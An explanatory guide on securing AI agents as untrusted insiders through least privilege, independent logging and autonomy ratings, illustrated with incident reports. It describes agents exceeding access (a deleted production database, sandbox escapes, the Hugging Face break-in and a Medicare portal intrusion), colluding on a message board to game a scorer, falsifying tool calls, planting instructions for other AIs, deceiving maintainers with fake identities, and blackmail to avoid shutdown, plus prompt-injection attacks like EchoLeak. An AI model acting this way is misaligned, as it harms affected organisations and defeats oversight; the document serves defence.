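# Treating AI agents as untrusted insiders: least privilege, and logging in proportion to autonomy and sensitivity

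## What it means to treat an AI agent as an untrusted insider

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to process invoices, answer customers and change program code, work that requires access to the organisation's data and systems. Treating the agent as an untrusted insider means limiting that access and recording how the agent uses it, without relying on the agent to behave well. The people who set the limits plan for the possibility that the agent will act badly, even if they do not suspect it of anything, much as a bank plans for dishonest cashiers while employing mostly honest ones.

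Most such agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Other software, called the harness, connects the model to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. In an agent that processes invoices, for example, the harness sends the model its instructions, a new invoice and a list of available tools. The model produces a request, known as a tool call, to look up the matching purchase order. The harness forwards the request to the purchasing database and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another tool call, perhaps to submit the payment. The cycle continues until the model returns a final answer or something interrupts it.

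Databases and payment systems should not act for every caller. They require a credential, such as a password, a key or a short-lived token, which identifies the caller and lets the system determine what the caller may do. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on its credentials and tools at least as much as on the model. A mediocre model can wipe a company's servers if it has an administrator's password, whereas a read-only key to one folder doesn't let even a brilliant model change anything there. These systems can also keep an audit log, a running record of who did what, when, and with what result.

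### Insiders and least privilege

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines an insider threat as the possibility that an insider will use authorised access, or knowledge of the organisation, in a way that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its data or systems. The harm may be unintentional, so the definition covers an accountant who emails the payroll to the wrong address as well as one who sells it. This breadth makes the term suitable for software, because nobody has to decide whether an agent can intend anything. The brief refers readers to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for more on insider threats.

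A firewall does little against someone who is already inside, so the usual defence is to limit what each insider can misuse. Security engineers call this least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the rule its classic form in 1975, when they wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a way to contain accidents and errors. For an agent, it means having only the access the present task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

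Security professionals began comparing AI agents to insiders well before the comparison became prominent in October 2026. Steve Wilson of the security firm Exabeam said in an interview in Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* (2025) that security teams should treat agents less like traditional software and more like insider threats. Two months later, Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, wrote that agents could become "double agents", according to IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'*. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), later argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, so the surrounding system has to allow for both. On 19 October, Abdo (2026) presented Microsoft's tools for this purpose in *Agents are your newest insiders.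 Security must move at their speed*. In a companion post quoted in Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*, his colleague Hayete Gallot used the phrase "agentic insiders" and complained that such agents often have more privileges than they need.

All of these people had something to sell, so their use of the comparison is weak evidence that it is a good one. Exabeam makes software for detecting insider threats, and the Microsoft posts accompanied a product launch, as The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* shows.

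### Two guides for organisations

Government agencies with no product to sell have reached a similar view. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes how an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, using the agent's legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while the agent appears to function normally. This is narrower than Microsoft's claim because it concerns an agent that someone has subverted, but the document also discusses at length agents that go wrong without an attacker.

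The agencies wrote for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, with separate advice for agent developers, vendors and operators. They sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools connect) and accountability. Overall, they advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

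OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, published in August 2026, is for chief information security officers and others who decide whether and how a company introduces agents. OpenAI sells the models and agents, and its guide aims to help customers deploy them safely and then entrust them with more. Its technical advice overlaps heavily with that of the agencies, but they differ on how much to attempt. A company that strictly followed the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would keep agents away from confidential customer records, whereas OpenAI considers how to contain an agent that reads such records and drafts replies. Many organisations already go further than the agencies advise, which is a reason to take containment seriously but doesn't show that the agencies' advice is wrong.

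### Why a limit can ignore the cause

An agent can do harm by mistake. Language models produce plausible answers when they do not know the correct ones, and an ambiguous instruction can lead an agent to do something its user did not intend.

An agent can also do harm because someone has manipulated it. The typical method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them.

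Finally, an agent can do harm while pursuing its assigned task by means nobody authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force a restart. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. In the post that Business Today quotes, Gallot traces such conduct to training that rewards results. Such conduct has also occurred in practice. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* recalls that over a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in a hack of the platform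 Hugging Face in July 2026.

A scenario from the agencies shows why a limit need not distinguish between these causes. An organisation gives a patching agent write access across the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

The cause could easily have been different. The agent might misread an honest request to free some disk space and count the firewall logs as clutter. Or it might find that a full disk is blocking the patch, and delete the logs to get the patch installed. The tool call is the same in every case, a deletion in the log directory. If the agent's credential doesn't permit writing there, the operating system refuses the call and a record kept on another machine shows the attempt, without anyone first having to work out why the agent made it.

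Other defences depend much more on the cause of a harmful attempt. Clearer instructions reduce misunderstandings. A filter for injected text catches some manipulation, but it doesn't help if nobody manipulated the agent. These measures are worth having because they make harmful attempts rarer, but limits on access determine what an attempt can achieve.

The cause of an agent's misbehaviour still matters, because it affects how hard the agent tries to get past a limit. An agent that has made an honest mistake may well stop and report when a system refuses its call, while one that is under an attacker's direction or very persistent about its task may look for another route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners so recommend regular tests of whether agents can get round their safeguards. Investigators also need to know the cause afterwards, to decide whether to rewrite an instruction,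 hunt for an intruder or withdraw a model. Gallot wants security tools to establish why an agent is acting as well as what it is doing, which she says will require more openness about what happens inside the model.

A larger qualification is that an agent can do harm without exceeding its limits. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) points out that an agent with entirely appropriate access can still encounter a malicious instruction hidden in an external document. OpenAI similarly notes of its customer-service example that requiring a person to approve each reply before it goes out does not undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record, or close every other path by which the record's contents might leave. Least privilege limits the harm an agent can do, but that harm can still be large when a task needs wide access.

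### Limits outside the model

The argument assumes that something other than the model enforces the limits. An instruction such as "never delete logs" usually works, but the model processes it along with all the other text it receives, including any that an attacker has inserted. The operating system, by contrast, checks file permissions independently of the model. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Abdo as saying, "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." He adds that the controls must sit where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them. Because defences against prompt injection are still immature, the Frontier Model Forum likewise favours fixed limits on tools and actions that nobody can override by manipulating what the model reads.

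OpenAI illustrates the difference with a coding agent assigned to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test, and the agent may follow them. But the repository's own rules block unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it into the main code, so the damage is limited to some wasted time and a bad proposal. In general, OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system itself enforces the payment threshold.

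It is less obvious which side of the line the harness falls on. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a natural control point, because the agent's actions pass through it. OpenAI cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. Both can be right, depending on where the harness runs. A harness on a separate server may restrain an agent well, but the agent may be able to change one that runs on the same laptop and under the same account as its commands.

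Records of an agent's actions should also be independent of the agent. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) summarises Nadella's proposal that every meaningful action should leave evidence that lets people reconstruct events without relying on the model's account. An agent's summary of its work may be accurate, but an agent that misunderstood its task will tend to misreport it too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also note that some AI systems have shown they can give false information about their actions. The agencies advise keeping agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs.

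The "Guardian Agents" in Microsoft's launch are AI systems that watch other agents and restrict them as their risk changes. A guardian is separate from the model it supervises, but it is also a model and may be open to the same errors and tricks. Wilson had warned in Computer Weekly that using AI to police agents might be impractical. OpenAI allows for review by a second model but insists that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. That seems right. A guardian can tighten fixed limits, but the argument for treating agents as insiders fails if the guardian replaces those limits.

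### How far the comparison with employees holds

OpenAI describes how an employee, conventional software and an agent would each handle the lapsing subscription differently. An employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and asks a manager. Conventional payment software stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing serves the task and attempt the payment. It has some of an employee's flexibility but not the sense of when to ask, and it lacks the fixed rules that make conventional software safe here.

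An agent also lacks an employee's fear of consequences. Organisations rely a good deal on employees knowing that they could lose their jobs or go to prison for stealing data. An agent has no salary or reputation to protect, and a threat in its instructions is only more text. Its developers can retrain it, which may change its conduct, but this is closer to repair than to deterrence.

Agents' speed and number increase the risk. A dishonest clerk has to go through files one at a time and may give up or be noticed, whereas an agent can make tool calls faster than any person can follow, and some agents can start others to share the work. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead others that read it. According to NDTV Profit, Nadella proposes having a different model or an independent mechanism verify high-impact actions, though he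 acknowledges that this cannot remove every risk.

Employees can be manipulated too, as phishing shows, but an employee who finds a note in an invoice telling her to forward her inbox knows not to treat it as an instruction from her employer. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and the Frontier Model Forum identifies the lack of a clear separation between the two as the root of prompt injection. If the agent stores the injected text in its memory, the text can keep affecting later tasks long after the original document is gone.

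Agents are much easier to manage than people in one respect. The owner can stop an agent mid-task, take away a tool, return to an earlier version or test the agent before it touches anything real. No employer has such powers over staff, but these powers have limits. OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, because a token already issued to another service can remain valid after the agent has stopped. Testing is also less conclusive than it is for conventional software. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, identical prompts can produce different actions, and agents may behave differently under evaluation.

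The agencies observe that governance designed for people does not always translate to agents. The following is a rough sorting of the usual insider controls by how well they translate. It is a judgement drawn from the considerations above, and no agency or company has published it as a standard.

| Control for employees | What becomes of it with an agent |
|---|---|
| Access limited to the job | Carries over, and can be stricter: access can expire with each task |
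| Separation of duties | Carries over, for instance as separate agents for reading and for acting, but two copies of one model check each other poorly |
| Activity logs and alerts for unusual behaviour | Carry over, though a picture of normal activity based on human pace and working hours will not fit |
| Periodic review of access rights | Insufficient alone; the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a check at every request |
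| Vetting before hiring | Becomes testing and checks on where the software came from |
| Policies and training | Become instructions and model training, which guide conduct and cannot serve as the barrier |
| Discipline and prosecution | Do not carry over to the agent |

OpenAI holds that agents, like employees, need identities of their own, but that organisations must not treat these as equivalent to workforce identities, the accounts through which staff sign in. An agent may act for an employee and be closely tied to her, but it should gain access by means suited to machines. If it uses her login, the audit log records its actions as hers, and anyone who suspends the account to contain the agent also locks her out. Microsoft takes the same position, and Help Net Security reports that its system can reduce an agent's permissions without reducing the employee's. Even when an agent has its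 own identity, OpenAI says, the person or organisation that deployed it remains responsible for the outcome. Nadella adds that a model provider's assurances do not remove that responsibility.

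## What agents have done with access they could reach

During 2026, AI agents deleted one company's production database, broke into another company's servers and entered a government statistics portal. In most cases, the organisations involved have published enough for readers to work out what access the agents had, which limits were missing and how long people took to notice. The cases below are grouped by the causes already described: mistakes, manipulation, and pursuit of a task by means nobody authorised. These causes overlap in practice, because an agent that starts by misunderstanding its situation may carry on after it has understood.

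### Mistakes

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database and the backups of its storage volume with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that held the data. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, during which some rental firms effectively could not operate.

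The agent had, or could obtain, access that let it delete live data, which writing code seldom requires. The same request also deleted the backups, which should have survived, and Railway's systems carried it out immediately. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Such a delay protects against engineers' mistakes as much as agents' mistakes.

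The loss was obvious to PocketOS without an audit log, and Crane wrote about it publicly the next day. He wrote as a customer who blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway's recovery of the data and its change of policy support the main facts. The "confession" in his title is weaker evidence because it is only the agent's own account. The case belongs under mistakes because Crane blames the agent and its suppliers, not an attacker.

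An agent can also be mistaken about where it is. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but nothing enforced this because of a configuration error in the environment, which the security firm Irregular had supplied. Claude took the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

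The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 began attacking production systems by mistake, but continued after it recognised what they were. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its actions would amount to a real attack, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic says even that model went further than the company would have wanted. All three models came from Anthropic, so an organisation that upgrades an agent's model can't assume the agent will behave the same way, even if the new model comes from the same developer.

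### Manipulation

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a deployed workplace assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and documents. An outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information by sending the employee one email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

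Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and it needed much of that access to be useful. But it had no barrier between a stranger's email and the company's confidential documents when it used both for one answer, and nothing reliably stopped the answer's contents from leaving the company. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because someone with fewer rights can get it to use its legitimate rights on their behalf. Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it before the researchers published, and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the route existed, but it doesn't show how often criminals use such routes.

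Agents can also try to manipulate other agents. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, an agent planted malicious instructions where it judged that other AI systems might read and follow them. Nobody had told it to do this. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes the attempt and reports AISI's assessment that the most serious attempts in the evaluation failed. Organisations that screen what outsiders send to their agents may also have to screen messages between those agents.

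### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the public internet. The agents could install software packages through an internal repository. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models to measure the models' full abilities.

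The agents used the package repository to leave each other messages and exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already publicly exposed. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The production compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July.

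Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. These agents hoped that material at Hugging Face would reveal how the automated scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

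About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. They were not a random sample, since many had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, but messages from other agents clearly affected what they did. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that would benefit the group. A test of one agent working alone would not detect this kind of influence.

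OpenAI had given the agents little access on paper, and an inventory of their permissions would have listed nothing more alarming than package installation. According to Wijk and colleagues, the permissions needed to install packages were enough to run the message board, because the repository did not isolate its users from one another. Until early July, many workloads had also shared one credential for the repository. The repository could reach the internet, so an agent that gained control of it also gained internet access.

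Narrow permissions did stop some attempts. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face machine and tried to use them to read secrets across the cluster, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it. OpenAI's own network controls also blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet, though the agent then reached it through the repository.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package repository. OpenAI took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity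 tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the message board. Agents set up a new board the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July and announced its part in them on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The monitoring tools had worked at least twice before the break-in, but OpenAI misinterpreted the alerts and made the wrong decision about whether to stop.

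Wijk and colleagues also found falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. These were small tests aimed at an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators relied on AI models to read most of the material, so they could have missed more skilful falsification. OpenAI also defined the period they studied, could redact non-public information, and kept the effectiveness of its safeguards outside the agreed scope. The investigators accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and their account of what the agents did and why is the best available from outside the company.

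This case may not fully apply to the agents a business uses. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, but without its usual safeguards. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, which is plausible, but the company's monitoring had just missed the attack. The point about the package repository depends less on the model, since any agent with access to a shared service may be able to use that service's own connections.

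### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal in June 2026 had a research task, whereas the assigned subject in ExploitGym was attacking software. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal test, to find information online about public spending on medicine. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then exploited a flaw in the public reporting interface of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

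OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The agent also retrieved non-public aggregate statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on 23 November.

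| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in eastern Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
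| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document what its agent had done, because it did not notice the intrusion until the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search its old records. It then chose to wait another four weeks before telling the agency. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to inform affected parties immediately. OpenAI's *How we will do better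 for Australia* (2026) acknowledges both the unauthorised access and the company's poor handling of the response.

Services Australia learned of the intrusion from an email sent by OpenAI. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's security staff then checked their own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said. An affected organisation has good reason to do this, since the agent's owner may have incomplete records and benefits if the incident appears small.

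The agent was an outsider to Services Australia, with no account there, but it was an insider at OpenAI and misused its internet connection. OpenAI evidently had no control that let the agent read public pages but stopped it from probing the servers behind them, and nobody noticed the attempt while it was under way. Such limits are hard to write for an agent that has to search the open web. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case doesn't show what a released product would do. It does weaken the explanation that agents attack systems only when someone has set them a hacking exercise.

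OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Its search through past records covers about 50 petabytes, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few organisations could pay for such a search, which is a reason to keep records that somebody can read as events happen.

### How often it happens

Unlike single incidents, AISI's July evaluation with the planted instructions has a known number of attempts. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

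In the most serious case, an agent tried for 34.5 hours to get malicious code into a public software project. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) describes how the agent invented several online identities. One vouched for the code, and another thanked the first for an independent review. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

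AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that block malicious cyber activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the instructions did not rule out using the internet or deceiving people, that the tasks were nearly impossible, and that AISI had not set up real-time monitoring. The institute learned of the problem on 28 July from unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained it within about an hour. AISI remains unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

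Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. The figure is also an average across seven very different models, only two of which produced any of the recorded actions. It is best read as evidence that such conduct was not a fluke under these conditions.

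Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 0.002 per cent, which is nearly four thousand times lower than AISI's figure. The models and tasks differed, and so did the agents' access to the internet. AISI's agents had it from the start, while Anthropic's reached it only when somebody had misconfigured a supposedly sealed environment. Anthropic's low figure therefore partly reflects how rarely those environments were misconfigured, and doesn't show that its models behave well when they can get out.

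In an older experiment closer to office work, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the inbox that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. It used only the email access that came with its job, and no person had to approve its messages before they went out. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said that it had seen no such conduct in real deployments. Developers have since replaced those models, and a low blackmail rate from a newer one would be hard to interpret because the scenario is public and the model may recognise it.

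None of these figures measures how likely an ordinary invoice or customer-service agent is to misbehave this year. The tests used unusual tasks, and most removed safeguards. Reported incidents come from real use, but without a count of the times nothing went wrong. Calculating a rate from PocketOS's loss would require knowing how many coding agents could have deleted a production database that month but didn't. The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed and disclosed, which nearly didn't happen with the Medicare intrusion. An organisation can better estimate this risk for its own agents by counting both the tasks they complete and the tool calls that its systems refuse or its reviewers find out of scope.

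## Rating an agent's autonomy, data and actions

An organisation can limit and watch only the agents it knows about, so rating starts with an inventory. OpenAI advises including pilots as well as production agents, and recording each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Pilots belong in the inventory because a developer trying out an idea often gives the agent her own wide access. The owner should be a named person who can answer for the agent and switch it off, since a team may dissolve while its agent keeps running.

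The most useful entries for rating an agent are what it can read, what it can change, and who or what it can contact. Contacts include people, outside websites and other agents, because data can leave through any of them. The table shows entries for four invented agents, used as examples from here on.

| Agent | Owner | Can read | Can change | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant | Head of technical writing | Published product manuals | Nothing | The writer using it |
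| Support agent | Customer service manager | Customer records and tickets | Draft replies stored in tickets | Customers, once a member of staff sends the reply |
| Medical-record summariser | Head of clinical records | Patient records | Nothing | The clinician who asked |
| Operations agent | Head of infrastructure | Server settings, system logs and fault tickets | Production servers | The cloud provider and the on-call engineer |

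The first version of an inventory will miss some agents, because staff connect agents to their mailboxes without telling anyone and suppliers add them to products the company already uses. A commentary in eCommerceNews Australia names Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce and ServiceNow as platforms whose embedded agents an inventory should include. To find others, a security team can look for accounts and keys that no employee uses, applications that staff have authorised to read their data, bills from model providers, and network traffic to those providers. These checks will still miss some agents, such as one working through an employee's browser session, because its activity looks much like the employee's.

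The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. Denying access also helps the company find unregistered agents, because an owner whose agent has stopped working will usually come forward. The company should make the first comparison well before it first denies access, because blocking an unregistered agent may halt an essential process such as payroll. Registration also has to be easy, because OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people toward less governed alternatives.

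### Three scales from 1 to 4

The following scales are illustrative, and no standards body publishes them in this form. The autonomy rating measures how far an agent acts without a person deciding or watching. Data sensitivity measures the harm done if someone discloses or alters the data the agent can reach. Action sensitivity measures how much harm the agent's actions can do and how hard those actions are to undo.

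| Score | Autonomy | Data | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests only | Public | No outside effect |
| 2 | Acts after a person approves | Internal; limited harm | Minor and easy to reverse |
| 3 | Acts alone while a person watches | Confidential; serious harm | Affects customers or other outsiders, or is hard to reverse |
| 4 | Acts unattended | Restricted; severe harm | Irreversible, or affects critical systems |

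Autonomy scores of 1 and 2 differ in how much effort a person has to make. At 1, the agent only makes a suggestion, so someone still has to do the work and will probably notice if the suggestion makes no sense. At 2, a person has to approve the action, but that can take a single click. A score of 3 requires someone watching who can follow what the agent is doing and stop it in time. The agencies caution that agents can outpace human monitoring, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with one request. An agent belongs at 4 if its worst action takes less time than the watcher needs to react.

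An agent that can alter public data should have a data score higher than 1. Reading a published price list harms nobody, but altering the list could do considerable damage.

None of the scales includes the likelihood that the agent will misbehave, although the agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely an ordinary office agent is to misbehave, and a low guess would become an excuse for wide access.

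### Published autonomy levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request or suggests actions for approval.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over at any time.
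- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it or when a consequential action needs a signature.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

These numbers do not convert neatly to the illustrative scale. An agent that needs approval for every action scores 2 on the illustrative scale and sits near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' range. Their "approver" level is the second highest, because an agent at that level does most of its work without asking. Their "observer" level applies whether or not anybody is reading the logs, which is the difference between 3 and 4 on the illustrative scale. They also allow the user to be another AI agent. That makes sense for designing how agents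 work together, but a security rating should count only people, since one manipulated agent may approve what another proposes.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. The autonomy score is therefore usually the easiest of the three for a deployer to lower, because that takes only a change of settings and some staff time, while the job often determines which data and actions the agent needs.

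Other published autonomy scales measure something different. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses levels from 0 to 4 that combine independence with technical ability, so an agent reaches level 2 by using tools with preset logic, whether or not a person approves each use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one whose lowest level is a system that can do a single automated task and whose next level is a system that can do a range of them. An agent that restarts servers unattended every night might score 1 on that scale and 4 on the one used here. The labels also conflict, since "consultant" describes the user in Feng and colleagues' scheme but the AI in another scheme in the compendium. An inventory should therefore record the level's description beside its number.

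The closest match is *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The autonomy dimension runs from a person involved in every action, through a person who can intervene while the agent acts, to no real-time oversight. Data sensitivity, authority to act and reversibility are scored separately.

Government guidance from 2026 supports the choice of factors more than the numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an agent gains independence in steps, but do not number the steps. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope and reversibility and to the agent's autonomy. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also lists exposure to sensitive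 data and links with external systems among the Singapore framework's factors.

### FIPS 199

US federal agencies have rated their information systems for two decades under FIPS 199, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). The standard covers three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality, when information gets out; of integrity, when someone alters it wrongly; and of availability, when people cannot use it. The agency rates the potential effect of each loss as low, moderate or high. Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003) explains that low means a limited effect on an agency's mission, finances or individuals, moderate means a serious effect, and high means a severe or catastrophic one.

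Data scores of 2, 3 and 4 correspond roughly to low, moderate and high ratings for confidentiality and integrity. The scale adds a score of 1 for data whose disclosure would hurt nobody. Availability belongs mostly under actions here, because an agent usually makes a system unavailable by acting on it.

FIPS 199 is a good model because it defines each level by harm, but its wording suits large government bodies, with a high level that extends to loss of life. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* says that definitions made for organisations such as the army and the CIA do not scale well to a university, and replaces them with its own. Other organisations will probably have to write their own definitions too, ideally with examples from their own files, so that two people rating the same agent have the same kind of harm in mind.

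### Reach, completed effect and blast radius

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent could bring about before someone or something independent of it must decide whether it may continue. The effective blast radius (or blast radius) is the harm the agent could still do with every enforced limit in place.

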